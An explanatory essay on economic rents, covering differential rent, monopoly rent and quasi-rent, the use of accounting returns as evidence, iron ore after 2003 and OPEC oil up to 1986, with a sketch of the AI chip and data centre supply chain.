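# Economic rents in iron ore, oil and chip making, and the likely returns on AI data centres

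## What is an economic rent, and how does it differ from an ordinary return?

An economic rent, unlike the rent a tenant pays a landlord, is the income an asset earns above the minimum needed to attract it to that use. If an investor would have built a mine for a profit of $100 million a year and the mine earns $400 million, $300 million is rent. The other $100 million is an ordinary return, just enough to compensate the investor for time and risk. A new project that earns only an ordinary return has zero net present value, meaning that its expected future cash, discounted at the return investors require, equals what it costs to build. Economists use the distinction to study industries such as iron ore, oil and chip making, where some owners have earned far more than was needed to attract their investment. It also bears on whether the companies now building data centres for artificial intelligence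 can expect to earn rents too.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) uses the same idea in *Appendix E* to its 2025 report on cloud computing. It treats profit as normal when the return on capital in a business equals what that capital could earn elsewhere at similar risk. If firms persistently earn more, other firms should enter or expand until the surplus has gone, so a rent that lasts needs an explanation.

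### Differential rent

The oldest explanation of economic rent is that some producers have better natural resources than others. David Ricardo, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), imagined three grades of land that yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn (a quarter is an old measure of grain) from the same labour and capital. While a small population needs only the best land, nobody pays to use it. Once people must farm the 90-quarter land too, a farmer does equally well farming that land free or paying 10 quarters to use the best land, so the best land rents for 10 quarters. When the 80-quarter land is farmed too, the rents on the three grades become 20, 10 and zero.

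Rent is therefore a result of high prices, not their cause. The worst land in use earns no rent, and the cost of growing corn there sets the price for everybody. If landlords gave up all their rents, Ricardo wrote, corn would cost the same and some farmers could "live like gentlemen". He used the word "rent" only for land, and objected when Adam Smith applied it to coal mines, because there the payment is for the coal itself. *Rentiership and intellectual monopoly in contemporary capitalism* (Baines and Hager, 2024) recounts how later economists extended the term to every factor of production. Differential rent now means the rent earned by any low-cost producer when a higher-cost producer sets the price.

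Suppose three iron ore mines can each dig ten million tonnes a year, at costs of $20, $50 and $90 a tonne, including an ordinary return. Arranged from lowest to highest cost, with the output each can supply, the mines form a cost curve. If buyers want 30 million tonnes, they need all three, and the $90 mine is the marginal producer, the highest-cost mine whose output is still needed. Over the years the price has to average about $90, because at a lower price the owner of that mine would stop reinvesting and leave buyers short, and at a higher price somebody would open another $90 mine.

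Now a fourth mine of the same size opens, with costs of $40 a tonne, and demand doesn't change. The three cheapest mines can meet all of the demand, so the $90 mine closes. If the remaining owners compete for sales, the price settles near $50.

| Mine's cost per tonne | Rent per tonne at a price of $90 | Rent per tonne at a price of $50 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $70 | $30 |
| $40 (new) | not yet open | $10 |
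| $50 | $40 | $0 |
| $90 | $0 | closed |

The $50 mine has the same ore, trucks and wages as before, but its rent has fallen from $40 a tonne to zero. Total rents fall from $1.1 billion a year to $400 million, and the buyers' bill falls from $2.7 billion to $1.5 billion. Differential rent can last for decades, as long as the better deposit keeps its advantage and buyers still need the worse ones. It shrinks when cheaper supply or weaker demand pushes out the highest-cost producers. Ricardo described both causes, though his cheaper supply came from better crop rotation and manure rather than a new mine.

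Poor mines lower the rents of good ones by adding to the supply of ore. Alfred Marshall argued the same about land in *Principles of Economics* (1890), calling the belief that poor land creates the rent of good land the reverse of the truth. If a flood had closed the $90 mine before the $40 mine opened, ore would have been scarcer, the price would have risen above $90, and the two surviving mines would have earned more.

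### Monopoly rent and quasi-rent

Monopoly rent arises when one seller, or a group acting together, restricts supply. Suppose the three remaining mine owners agree not to sell below $89 a tonne, just low enough to keep the $90 mine shut. Each earns $39 a tonne more than under competition, even the owner of the $50 mine, who has no cost advantage over the other two. The extra income lasts until a member breaks the agreement, an outsider finds another low-cost deposit, buyers switch to a substitute or a government intervenes.

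A scarce resource can earn a rent without being a monopoly. John Stuart Mill, in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), corrected earlier writers who thought farm produce always sells at a monopoly value because it yields a rent on top of profit. He argued that nothing can have a monopoly value if anyone willing to bear the cost can increase its supply indefinitely. Marshall added that even if all land were equally good and fully occupied, its owners would earn a monopoly rent only if they combined and restricted output.

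Marshall added the idea of quasi-rent, a temporary surplus on equipment already built. He explained it with an imaginary shower of meteoric stones, harder than diamond and able to cut anything. If the stones never wear out and nobody can find more, their owners' income depends only on manufacturers' demand, and all of it is rent. If the stones are instead brittle, and anyone can quickly fetch replacements from an inexhaustible store at a steady cost, the owners earn ordinary interest on that cost however strong the demand, because a small rise in price brings many more stones to market. Most real equipment lies between these cases. It lasts for some years and takes time to replace, so a surge in demand can lift its earnings well above ordinary interest for a while, and a slump can push them well below.

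New supply ends a quasi-rent. Marshall compared the process to a valve held shut by a spring, with the spring representing the cost of production. The valve opens and new machines come in when their expected earnings exceed ordinary interest plus depreciation. If they are expected to earn less, the existing stock shrinks as it wears out, which can be slow. If $45 of the $90 mine's cost is wages and fuel, and the rest is a return on money already spent, its owner does better to keep digging at any price above $45. The price could then stay below $50 for some time after the new mine opens, and even efficient owners would earn less than they had planned.

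Ricardo remarked that manufacturers would earn a rent like the landlord's if each year's new machinery were less efficient than the old, because owners of the older machines would have an advantage. Computer chips, however, have improved for decades, so owners of old chips compete with newer, better ones.

### Why a high profit margin does not prove a rent

Profit margin, which is profit as a share of sales, is easy to find in company accounts but is a poor guide to rent because it leaves out how much capital the sales required. A supermarket that makes 3 cents of profit on each dollar of annual sales, and needs 20 cents of assets to do so, earns 15% a year on its capital. A business that makes 30 cents on each dollar but needs $5 of assets earns 6%.

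Sunk research costs distort margins too. Suppose a company spends $1 billion designing a chip that then costs $100 to make, and sells ten million of them at $200 each. Half of its revenue is gross profit, but that profit only repays the design cost, without interest. Bork and Sidak (2013) argue more generally in *The Misuse of Profit Margins to Infer Market Power* that high margins are consistent with dynamic competition where sunk investment is high, and that superior management can also produce them.

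Survivorship makes this worse. If five companies each spend $1 billion on a design and only one design sells, the winner must bring in at least $5 billion for an investor who could not tell them apart beforehand to expect to break even. Anyone who looks only at the winner sees a large profit. A single company's good years can mislead in a similar way. Marshall described solid firms earning 50% on their capital in one good year, which made up for lean years past and to come.

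The ordinary return is higher in a riskier business. A standard way to estimate it is the capital asset pricing model, in which the required return on shares equals the risk-free rate plus beta times the extra return that investors demand from the stock market as a whole. Beta measures how strongly the company's shares move with the market. For large cloud businesses, the CMA put the real risk-free rate at 0.2–0.3%, the real return on the market at 6.2–7.5% and beta at 1.0–1.1. After adding inflation and allowing for tax, it arrived at a required return of roughly 10–14% a year before tax. A profit of 12% on capital could therefore be ordinary in that business but include a large rent in a safer one.

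Reported profit also depends on depreciation, the yearly charge by which accountants spread the cost of equipment over its life. In January 2023 Google lengthened the assumed life of its servers from four years to six. Applying the new assumption to 2022 raises its cloud division's operating margin for that year from −11% to −7%, with the same servers and customers.

### What return on invested capital adds, and where it misleads

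Return on invested capital is yearly operating profit after tax divided by the money tied up in the business. Unlike a margin, it accounts for the capital used, so investors can compare it directly with the return they require. The CMA applied a similar measure, before tax, to Amazon's cloud division, AWS. From 2020 to 2024, AWS earned between 28% and 37% a year on one measure of capital and between 23% and 29% on the CMA's most cautious measure, all well above the 10–14% benchmark. The regulator's *Summary of final decision* concluded that AWS and Microsoft had for several years earned cloud returns substantially above their cost of capital. These returns cover all cloud services, and the CMA did not have the data to separate out AI.

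The ratio can still mislead badly for a business full of short-lived machines. A machine that costs $100, lasts four years and brings in $31.55 of cash at the end of each year gives the investor a return of 10% a year. If 10% is the ordinary return, $31.55 is the machine's user cost of capital, which is the required return plus the machine's loss in value. An accountant who writes off $25 a year reports the same profit every year, $6.55. But the book value at the start of each year falls from $100 to $75, $50 and $25, so the reported return climbs from 6.5% to 8.7%, 13.1% and 26.2%. The same ordinary investment therefore seems to fall short of 10% when the machine is new and to earn a rent when it is old.

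A company's reported return also depends on how fast it grows. A company that increases its purchases of these machines by 10% a year reports a return of exactly 10% once it holds all four ages. One that increases them by 50% a year reports about 8.8%, because new machines make up a larger share of its book value. A low reported return during a building boom is therefore weak evidence that the projects are bad, and a high return from a company that has stopped investing is weak evidence of rent.

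Leaving assets off the books can make a company's return on capital look too high. AWS told the CMA that its capital should include its brand and goodwill (the amount a buyer pays for a company above the value of its identifiable assets). Microsoft complained that the calculation ignored early investments in its cloud that it had since written off. The CMA accepts an intangible asset only if the company incurred the cost mainly for future earnings, the cost came on top of ordinary running costs, and it created a separately identifiable asset. It found that brand and goodwill failed these conditions. It told Microsoft that the calculation also left out the early returns from those investments.

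The CMA was right to be wary of goodwill in particular. Someone who buys a rent-earning asset at its full market price pays the seller for the future rents in advance, and then earns only an ordinary return. If the purchase price is counted as capital, the ratio of profit to capital no longer shows the rent, even though customers pay as much as before.

### The dispute over company accounts

Fisher and McGowan (1983) argued in *On the Misuse of Accounting Rates of Return to Infer Monopoly Profits* that, because of these defects, nobody can infer anything about economic profitability, let alone monopoly, from accounting returns. In *On the Misuse of the Profits-Sales Ratio to Infer Monopoly Power*, Fisher (1987) found margins on sales little better and traced large errors to how capital is valued and, above all, to how an investment's benefits are spread over time.

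Long and Ravenscraft (1983), two economists at the US Federal Trade Commission, replied in *The Usefulness of Accounting Profit Data* that Fisher and McGowan's examples were extreme. Fisher and McGowan had assumed a true return of 15%, which was the average return on shareholders' equity, when the return on total assets was 7.8%. With the lower figure, the largest gap between accounting and true returns in one set of examples fell from 10.9 percentage points to 3.9. With straight-line depreciation, which large manufacturers used for about 80% of their assets, it fell to 1.8. Long and Ravenscraft also cited a study by Thomas Stauffer of nine industries where he expected large distortions, but where the correlation between accounting and economic returns was still 0.79.

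That is good evidence that accounts can roughly rank industries, but much weaker evidence about any single company. Stauffer expected small corrections for firms with little research spending, quick construction and few fixed assets relative to working capital. Pharmaceuticals was an exception, and chip makers and data centre owners do not fit his description well either.

A more careful method uses cash. Oxera's *Assessing profitability in competition policy analysis* (2003), written for the UK's Office of Fair Trading, recommends treating a business as if an investor had bought it at the start of a period and sold it at the end. The return is the rate r that solves

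V₀ = C₁/(1+r) + C₂/(1+r)² + … + (C_T + V_T)/(1+r)^T

where C is each year's net cash flow, and V₀ and V_T are the values of the assets at the start and the end. To detect excessive profit, the analyst values the assets at what it would cost to replace them with modern equivalents. The method escapes the arbitrary depreciation schedule, but it leaves the analyst with two valuations to defend. Oxera also allows that a high result may come from efficiency, a business cycle, a windfall or an innovation whose rewards will soon fade.

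Baines and Hager raise a deeper objection, quoting the economist Beth Stratford's view that there is "no practical way to distinguish the rent component within any given income". Rent is income above what an asset could earn in its next best use, but that alternative income may itself contain rents. Baines and Hager also say that analysts can draw accurate cost curves only for a few industries with fairly uniform products, such as mining and oil. The objection is strong against any claim to know a company's exact rent, but weaker against a claim that returns of 30%, sustained for a decade against a required return of 10–14%, contain some rent. Cost curves can give direct estimates for ore and oil, but the case for chips and data centres has to rest on long runs of returns, together with evidence on why rivals have or have not entered.

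### Three tests and the AI supply chain

Marshall's stones suggest ways to test for a rent. One test is whether rivals can copy the asset at a similar cost. If they can, its owner should not expect more than an ordinary return for long. Another is how fast supply responds to a higher price, which economists call supply elasticity and always state over a given period. An asset that rivals can copy but that takes five years to build can earn a large quasi-rent for those five years.

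The remaining test is which input in the chain of production is scarcest, because a boom in the final product does not enrich everyone who helps to make it. Marshall considered a sudden tax on printing. Compositors (the workers who set type) and owners of printing machines would bear much of the loss, because their skills and machines had little use outside the trade, while clerks, porters and steam engines could soon be employed elsewhere. In a boom, the gains should likewise go to those who supply an input that production depends on and that nobody can quickly supply more of. Suppliers of easily replaced inputs would keep earning about what they could earn elsewhere.

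Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, describe the AI supply chain to which these tests apply. Equipment makers such as ASML and Applied Materials sell machines to foundries, which manufacture chips designed by other companies. The best-known foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. Memory makers such as Micron supply modules that are placed close to the processor. Designers such as Nvidia and AMD sell the resulting GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, and server makers build them into racks. Data centre owners buy the racks and rent out compute (processing capacity), usually by the GPU-hour. These owners include hyperscalers, which are very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and neoclouds, which are newer companies such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out GPUs. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent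 much of that capacity to train and run their models, then charge customers for the output by subscription or by the amount of text processed. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the main hardware segments as oligopolies with high margins and substantial barriers to entry. Google designs chips, owns data centres and develops models, and like other integrated companies it does not publish separate profits for its AI research units.

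## Why did iron ore miners earn large rents after 2003?

After 2003, Chinese steelmakers needed more iron ore each year than miners could quickly supply. The price rose enough to make some very high-cost mines worth running, and at times it rose well above that level. Companies with good deposits in Brazil and in the Pilbara, a region of Western Australia, sold ore at the same price but produced it for a fraction of the cost. By 2015, new mines had removed much of their extra profit. The best miners still earn a differential rent from their lower costs, although it has shrunk in 2026.

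### Prices from 2003 to 2026

China's steel output rose from about 220 million tonnes in 2003 to about 800 million in 2013, and its annual imports of iron ore rose from about 150 million tonnes to about 820 million. At first, mills bought most of this ore at a benchmark price that the big miners and leading steelmakers negotiated once a year. The benchmark rose by 71.5% in 2005 and by at least 65% in 2008. Spot prices, which are for immediate delivery, often rose faster. When they did, a mill with an annual contract could buy ore for less than its market value, and so kept some of the rent that the miner would otherwise have earned.

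The benchmark system broke down after the financial crisis of 2008, when spot prices dropped below the benchmark and some Chinese mills bought on the spot market instead. By 2010 the Australian miner BHP had moved most of its Asian sales to quarterly prices based on an index. Its largest rivals, Vale of Brazil and the Anglo-Australian company Rio Tinto, followed within the year, according to Australian Mining Review's *Who controls the iron ore market?* The market was recovering by then, and the index price was 99.7% above the previously negotiated price. The new contracts moved rent from the mills to the miners without making ore any scarcer, and the miners also took on the risk of a fall in prices.

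The spot price peaked at about $190 a tonne in February 2011. High prices had already led miners to build many new mines, mainly in Australia, and the new ore arrived as the growth of Chinese steel output slowed. By August 2014 the price was about $88, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Statement on Monetary Policy* (2014). It fell to about $40 in December 2015.

Chinese stimulus then revived construction and the price recovered. It passed $120 in mid-2019, after a dam collapse at one of Vale's mines cut Brazilian exports. The RBA's *The Recent Increase in Iron Ore Prices* (2019) examines this rebound. The price reached a record of about $230 in May 2021 and was back near $80 by late 2022.

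The price stayed roughly between $100 and $110 in the first half of 2026, according to the data company Kpler (2026). By 27 October, Singapore futures had fallen to $89.25, their lowest since September 2024 (MiningMX, *Iron ore hits two-year low on weak China demand and surging supply*, 2026). They reached $88.45 on 17 November (Металлургический бюллетень, *Фьючерсы на железную руду в Китае упали до минимума за четыре года*, 2026). That is close to the August 2014 price, although US consumer prices have risen by more than a third since then.

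### Why the low-cost mines earned so much

The RBA described a cost curve that covers most of the world's iron ore production and ranks mines by average variable cost, including wages, processing and, where the data allow, transport. Australian and Brazilian mines tend to have low costs and Chinese mines high costs. Chinese ore is lower in quality and costs more to process, and the mines are far inland, so transport to the steel mills is expensive. As long as the mills needed Chinese ore as well as imports, its cost helped to set the price of all iron ore.

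Pilbara ore is richer in iron than Chinese ore, and much of it needs little more than crushing and screening before miners ship it. Trains more than two kilometres long carry it to the coast on railways that the mining companies own, and the voyage to China is far shorter than the one from Brazil. The owner of a poor Chinese deposit could buy similar trucks but could not replicate the ore or the access to the coast. A railway and a port cost billions of dollars whether they carry ten million tonnes a year or a hundred million, so an established miner can often expand for less than a newcomer would pay to start.

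A newcomer with good ore needed years to prove the deposit, obtain permits, raise money and build the transport. Until new supply arrived, mills bid against one another for the available ore, and the price could exceed even what the marginal mine needed. The miners' surplus around 2011 was therefore partly a quasi-rent and partly a differential rent. New investment reduced both by relieving the shortage and changing the cost curve, which the RBA found had shifted outward and flattened as low-cost capacity opened in Australia and, to a lesser extent, Brazil.

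When the cost curve is flatter, the marginal producer's cost is closer to other miners' costs, so low-cost miners earn less per tonne. In 2014 the RBA still judged that most Australian production was profitable at $88, even after allowing for some of the costs that the curve omits. The curve also excludes a return on capital, so a company needs a higher price than the curve shows to justify building a new mine.

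### The rent on a tonne of Fortescue's ore

Fortescue's *FY26 Full Year Results* (2026) give enough detail to estimate the rent at one large Pilbara miner. In the year to June 2026, the company received $90.70 per dry tonne for hematite, its main type of ore. Its "C1" cost, the direct cost of mining the ore, processing it and getting it onto a ship, was $18.74 per wet tonne.

Subtracting one from the other gives $72, which is much too high. A wet tonne contains less ore than a dry one, and C1 leaves out sea freight, royalties, head office costs, depreciation and any return on the money invested. The figures in the table are instead totals from the whole company's accounts, divided by the 201.4 million tonnes it sold.

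| Fortescue, year to June 2026 | $ million | $ per tonne sold |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16,966 | 84 |
| Cost of sales before depreciation | 7,343 | 36 |
| Administration | 579 | 3 |
| Depreciation and amortisation | 2,872 | 14 |
| Ordinary return, at 12% before tax | 2,530 | 13 |
| Rent before company tax | 3,642 | 18 |

Capital here is equity plus net debt, which averaged $21.1 billion between the start and end of the year. The 12% is an assumption, and changing it by one percentage point changes the rent by about $1 a tonne. Deducting the $797 million that Fortescue spent on research, exploration, development and related items would reduce the rent by another $4 a tonne, though some of that money had little to do with the ore it sold that year. The royalty is a cost to the company, but it goes to the public owner of the ore, much like the rent Ricardo's farmers paid. At Western Australia's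 rate of 7.5% for crushed ore, it comes to about $6 a tonne, so the company and the state together received roughly $24 a tonne in rent.

A price that gives Fortescue's existing owners a surplus on what they spent may still be too low to justify building a second Fortescue. Fortescue built much of its railway and port more than a decade ago, and its accounts carry them at their original cost less depreciation. If replacing all of its assets would cost two-thirds more than their book value, the extra depreciation and required return would use up the whole $18 surplus.

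The rent is also very sensitive to the ore price. Most costs stay the same when ore gets cheaper, so a fall of $10 a tonne would remove about half of the $18 rent. Costs have been rising too. MacroBusiness' *Pilbara killer squeezes the brains out of Fortescue* (2026) reported that Fortescue's C1 cost reached $21.98 in the September 2026 quarter, partly because diesel became more expensive. FNArena's *Rising Costs Hit Fortescue Hard* reported that Morgan Stanley expects the company's return on invested capital to fall from 14% to 8%. Australia's company tax is 30%, so a required return of 12% before tax is 8.4% after tax. On Morgan Stanley's forecast, the rent would therefore be roughly gone.

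### How large was the surplus across the industry?

BHP earns a much higher return on capital than Fortescue, although their costs and prices are similar. In BHP's *Financial results for the year ended 30 June 2026* (2026), the return on capital employed was 41% at its Pilbara iron ore business and 26.1% for the whole company. SteelOrbis' *BHP's FY 2025-26 earnings rise on record iron ore shipments* put the average price of BHP's Pilbara ore at $84.56 a tonne and the unit cost at $19.66. BHP has mined in the Pilbara since the 1960s, so part of the gap with Fortescue probably comes from old assets with a low book value. But even if the recorded capital were doubled, the Pilbara business would still return about 20%.

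Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office has estimated the surplus mine by mine. Its *Big corporations tax (coal and mining)* (2025) costed an Australian Greens proposal for a 40% tax on the super profits of individual mining projects. For each iron ore mine, the analysts subtracted operating costs from forecast revenue. They then deducted the capital already invested, spread over five years and increased annually by the ten-year government bond rate plus two percentage points. They spread new investment over ten years and carried losses forward, but did not let one mine's losses reduce another's super profits.

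The tax would raise A$48.5 billion over four years, about two-thirds of it from iron ore. At the 40% tax rate, the iron ore share implies super profits of about A$20 billion a year.

That figure is an imperfect measure of rent. The method doesn't deduct royalties, so the figure includes the rent that state governments already collect. The method also allows a lower return on old capital than most mining investors would accept, and no explicit return on new capital, which makes the surplus look larger. But deducting all the old capital within five years makes the early surplus look smaller. Once those deductions end, the estimated revenue from all minerals jumps from A$11.1 billion in 2029–30 to A$19.4 billion the next year. The estimates also depend on the government's price forecasts, which were based on the assumption that ore would fall to about $60 a tonne during 2026.

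Profit margins also suggest large rents, though less precisely. Mining margins in Australia have averaged about 28% since 2007, against about 11% in other industries, according to Bui (2026), in *The Economics of Taxing Natural Resources*. Bui, an economist at the financial company AMP, sees the gap as a case for higher royalties, which average about 6.4% of the value of production. But mining needs a lot of capital. Fortescue has to make about 15 cents on each dollar of sales to earn 12% on its capital, so a good part of the gap is an ordinary return. The mining figures also cover coal, gas and other minerals.

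### What new mines did to the rent

High prices attracted entrants. Andrew Forrest founded Fortescue in 2003, when BHP and Rio Tinto owned the railways in the Pilbara, and the company built its own line and port. It first shipped ore in 2008 and now ships about 200 million tonnes a year. Much of that ore is fairly low-grade. Fortescue's two lowest-grade products contain about 55% and 56.5% iron, according to *接下来，压力给到澳大利亚铁矿石巨头* (好望角view, 2026). The standard benchmark was 62% for a long time. Mills pay less for lower-grade ore, but Fortescue could still earn a rent because other suppliers had much higher costs.

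Roy Hill, a Pilbara mine controlled by Hancock Prospecting, had worse timing. Lenders agreed to finance it in early 2014, when ore cost more than $100 a tonne. Its first cargo left in December 2015, when ore cost about $40. Several companies had planned expansions in response to the same high prices, and the new ore reached the market at about the same time.

These newcomers and the established miners' expansions helped to drive high-cost mines out of the market and lowered the price for every miner. The best miners still earned more than an ordinary return, because there were few other places where companies could mine as cheaply as in the Pilbara. Depletion also limits how long cheap supply can last. Hancock said in June 2026 that it would cut output at Roy Hill to extend the mine's life by a decade (Argus Media, *Australia's Hancock to cut Roy Hill iron ore production*, 2026). The iron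 content of Pilbara ore is falling as the mines age, and Kpler notes that the main benchmark moved from 62% to 61% iron in 2026 as a result.

Simandou, in Guinea, is the largest new source of ore since the Pilbara expansions. Companies had known about its exceptionally rich deposits for decades, but the ore lies in hills far from the sea, so Rio Tinto and its partners, including Chinese state-owned companies, had to build a railway of about 600 kilometres and a new port. Market Index's *Is Simandou really a Pilbara killer?* describes the project as two decades in the making. When data in mid-May 2026 pointed to rising output there, iron ore futures fell from $111.60 a tonne to $96.70 in six weeks.

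Simandou's owners plan to produce 120 million tonnes a year. China imports more than a billion tonnes, so the mine could eventually replace roughly a tenth of China's current imports. That is enough to displace a good deal of high-cost ore and flatten the cost curve again. The mine's contribution to this year's price fall is harder to judge, because Chinese steel demand weakened at the same time and stocks at Chinese ports were already high.

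### China's central ore buyer

Chinese officials have also tried to reduce the miners' rents by bargaining. In 2022 the government set up China Mineral Resources Group (CMRG), a state-owned company, to buy ore on behalf of many mills that had previously bought separately. Economists call a single large buyer's ability to hold down prices monopsony power. Rent is an obvious target for such a buyer because a miner earning $18 a tonne more than it needs will probably keep producing if that surplus falls to $15.

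CMRG has put pressure on miners mainly by refusing particular kinds of ore. In September 2025, according to news reports at the time, it told mills to stop buying Jimblebar fines, a BHP product. BHP reached an agreement in April 2026, and some Jimblebar ore now sells at a discount to an index of spot prices in Chinese ports. Mining Weekly's *Anglo strikes year-long iron-ore deal with China's State buyer* (2026) reported in August that Kumba, a South African producer that is part of Anglo American, had signed a one-year deal. Rio Tinto settled in October.

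Fortescue has not settled. CMRG told some mills to stop collecting some port cargoes of its two lowest-grade products from mid-July, according to a Reuters report cited by 好望角view. These products made up 43% of Fortescue's shipments in the September quarter. The company shipped 46.8 million tonnes that quarter but sold 42.9 million, and it expected its stocks to grow by another 4–5 million tonnes in October. It has warned that it may have to change its production plans if the talks continue beyond 2026.

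An analyst at JPMorgan asked Fortescue's managers why they did not just concede about $1 a tonne. Dino Otranto, who runs the mining business, asked in reply whether a short-term deal would serve the long-term interests of the company, the industry and Australia. A $1 cut on about 180 million dry tonnes a year would cost Fortescue about $180 million. Fortescue can sell some ore outside China, and its deliveries to India rose from almost nothing in the first half of the year to 800,000 tonnes in September. But China still takes about 85% of its shipments.

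So far the discounts are small. Goldman Sachs estimates them at about 2.7% for BHP and 2.1% for Rio Tinto, according to MiningMX's *China's state buyer could cost Australian miners $8bn, says Goldman Sachs* (2026). Traders told the bank that CMRG wants about 3% from Fortescue on its two lowest-grade ores. Goldman expects the three companies to lose a combined $8 billion or so in earnings over ten years, including $2.9 billion at Fortescue. Fortescue's loss would be less than $1.50 on each tonne it sells, whereas futures have fallen by more than $20 a tonne since May.

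The buyer now purchases for more than half of China's mills, and Goldman expects its influence on prices to increase. Benjamin Picton, a Rabobank strategist quoted in FXStreet's *Iron* (2026), said Australian producers were exploring state-backed marketing in response. If they sold jointly and held back supply, they could add a monopoly rent to their differential rent, and the price would depend more on bargaining between the producers and the buyer than on the cost curve.

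### Why Chinese steel mills did not keep the surplus

The steel mills that bought this ore had the same booming demand as the miners but earned very little for most of the period. The China Iron and Steel Association, which represents large producers, reported that its members' profits were 0.04% of sales in 2012, when ore averaged nearly $130 a tonne. Even in 2015, when the ore price sank towards $40, the members lost a total of about 65 billion yuan (roughly $10 billion). Steelmakers need roughly a dollar of assets for each dollar of annual sales, so these margins were far below an ordinary return.

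Many companies can order a steel mill from specialist suppliers, just as they can a data centre. Chinese firms could build one in a year or two, often with help from local governments that wanted jobs and tax revenue, and by the 2010s China had far more capacity than it needed. Increasing the supply of ore took much longer. A mill uses about 1.6 tonnes of ore for each tonne of steel. If the steel price rises by $48 a tonne while the supply of ore is fixed, competing mills will bid up ore by as much as $30 a tonne, at which point the whole $48 goes to the miners. When ore gets cheaper and mills have spare capacity, they compete by cutting the steel price, and most of the benefit goes to steel buyers.

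Steelmakers were also slow to shut plants. Once a blast furnace was built, its owner had reason to keep it running as long as the steel price covered ore, coal and wages. Local governments and state banks kept weak mills open to protect jobs. Profits could therefore stay below an ordinary return for years without much capacity closing.

The mills did earn more when the government restricted steelmaking. From 2016 it closed about 150 million tonnes of capacity, and the association's members made almost 7% on sales in 2018. They made about 5% in 2021, when ore was at its most expensive but officials had ordered steel output to fall. By 2024 their margin had fallen to 0.7%. Smith (2026) reported in *Australia's Fortescue warns of possible operations hit as China state buyer talks* that mills still had thin margins in October 2026. If CMRG wins a discount on every extra tonne a mill buys, competition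 will probably force mills to pass most of it on to steel buyers. But if each mill gets only a fixed allocation of cheap ore, it could keep the saving, as mills with annual contracts did before 2010.

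## Who earned the rents in oil, and who did not?

Oil has yielded two main kinds of rent since 1973. Owners of cheap fields, mostly around the Persian Gulf, earn a differential rent because the world also needs oil that costs far more to extract. Governments in the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) have often agreed to limit their output, which has added a monopoly rent. Governments of exporting countries took most of the money, though companies with fields outside OPEC also did well. In the 2010s, American shale drillers had a growing market and new technology, but most earned less than an ordinary return.

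### Cheap fields and withheld output

Oil fields differ in cost mainly because of geology. At Ghawar in Saudi Arabia, the world's largest field, extraction cost an average of about $3 a barrel between 1970 and 2014, compared with $12 for offshore fields in Norway and $24 for shale in North Dakota. These figures come from *(Mis)Allocation, Market Power, and Global Oil Extraction* (Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2019). The table divides those years into four shorter periods and gives prices and costs in 2009 dollars. Its Saudi figure is the cost of the median barrel, and its middle row gives the cost that only 5% of barrels produced outside OPEC exceeded.

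| Dollars per barrel | 1970–79 | 1980–89 | 1990–99 | 2000–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average oil price | 20 | 40 | 21 | 59 |
| High-cost barrel outside OPEC | 6.7 | 15.6 | 9.2 | 28.2 |
| Typical Saudi barrel | 2.3 | 5.6 | 2.3 | 5.4 |

In the last period, a typical Saudi barrel cost about $23 less than a high-cost barrel elsewhere, a rough estimate of the differential rent. The price was another $31 above the cost of the high-cost barrel. Only part of that $31 was monopoly rent, because the cost figures leave out exploration, taxes and a return on capital, and because demand at times grew faster than companies could drill.

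Idle capacity is better evidence of a cartel. The MIT economist Morris Adelman pointed out in the magazine Regulation (2004) that OPEC countries had spare capacity during every oil price upheaval. Their costs were so far below the price that each would have pumped more if it had been acting alone.

Holding back cheap oil also raises the differential rent, because buyers then need more oil from expensive fields. In the earlier example, four iron ore mines had costs of $20, $40, $50 and $90 a tonne, and the price was $50. If the owner of the $20 mine dug only half as much ore, buyers would need the $90 mine again and the price would return to $90. The owner would earn $70 on each of five million tonnes instead of $30 on each of ten million, so its rent would rise from $300 million to $350 million. But the $50 mine's rent would rise from zero to $400 million without its owner holding back any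 ore. Every member of a cartel would therefore prefer that other members cut their output.

### How OPEC raised the price

In 1970 Saudi Light crude sold for $1.21 a barrel, of which 89 cents was tax, according to *The first oil price explosion 1971-1974* (Adelman, 2009). The Western oil companies that produced it received the other 32 cents, from which they had to pay their costs. By the end of 1974 the price was about $11, and the companies received a fee of 30–50 cents. The Saudi government therefore took nearly all of the increase.

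Arab exporters began cutting production by 5% a month in October 1973, during a war with Israel, and stopped selling oil to the United States. In December OPEC raised its asking price to $11.65, more than four times the level of mid-1973, according to the American Association of Petroleum Geologists. Adelman argued in Regulation that the embargo itself achieved little, because tankers could take other countries' oil to America. Total output did fall, but only slightly, and he blamed panic buying for much of the price rise.

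The price stayed high for years because oil users were slow to change their habits and equipment, and because OPEC members left capacity idle. Panic cannot explain why it stayed high for so long. *OPEC at High Noon 1974-1981* (Adelman, 1992) found that the cartel's members bore the whole burden of cutting output to support the price. Milton Friedman had wrongly predicted in March 1974 that the Arab exporters could not keep oil at $10 for long, even if they cut their output to zero.

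The inflation-adjusted price of oil doubled again in 1979–80, during and after the Iranian revolution. Saudi Arabia cut its output in January 1979, when the revolution had already reduced supply. OPEC then treated the panic prices in the spot market as a guide to what buyers would pay in the long run. By 1981 oil cost $34 a barrel. In *The cartel in retreat*, Adelman considered this far above the price that would have earned the cartel the most.

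Western companies lost most of their ownership of Middle Eastern oil in these years, but they also received the higher price for oil they produced elsewhere. By the end of the 1970s they earned nearly $10 a barrel at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, according to MERIP (1984), a publisher of research on the Middle East. That was 10 to 20 times their profit per barrel in the Middle East. Like the owner of the $50 mine, they gained from a restriction while others bore its cost.

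### Why the price collapsed in 1986

High prices gradually reduced demand for OPEC's oil. *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse* (Gately, 1986) reports that world oil consumption fell by about 10% between 1979 and 1983, while output rose in Mexico, the North Sea and many smaller producing countries. Companies had already found the North Sea and Alaskan fields in the late 1960s, so not all of the new oil was a response to high prices. Demand for OPEC's oil fell by nearly 40% in three years, and its members had to decide who would cut production.

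Saudi Arabia cut its output the most. By 1985 it was producing over 60% less than in 1979, and according to Adelman its exports were close to zero late that year. Other OPEC members had also promised to limit their output but often sold more than their quotas. The Saudis then stopped supporting the price and offered to match any competitor's. OPEC output rose by about a quarter between August 1985 and mid-1986, and oil fell to about $12 a barrel.

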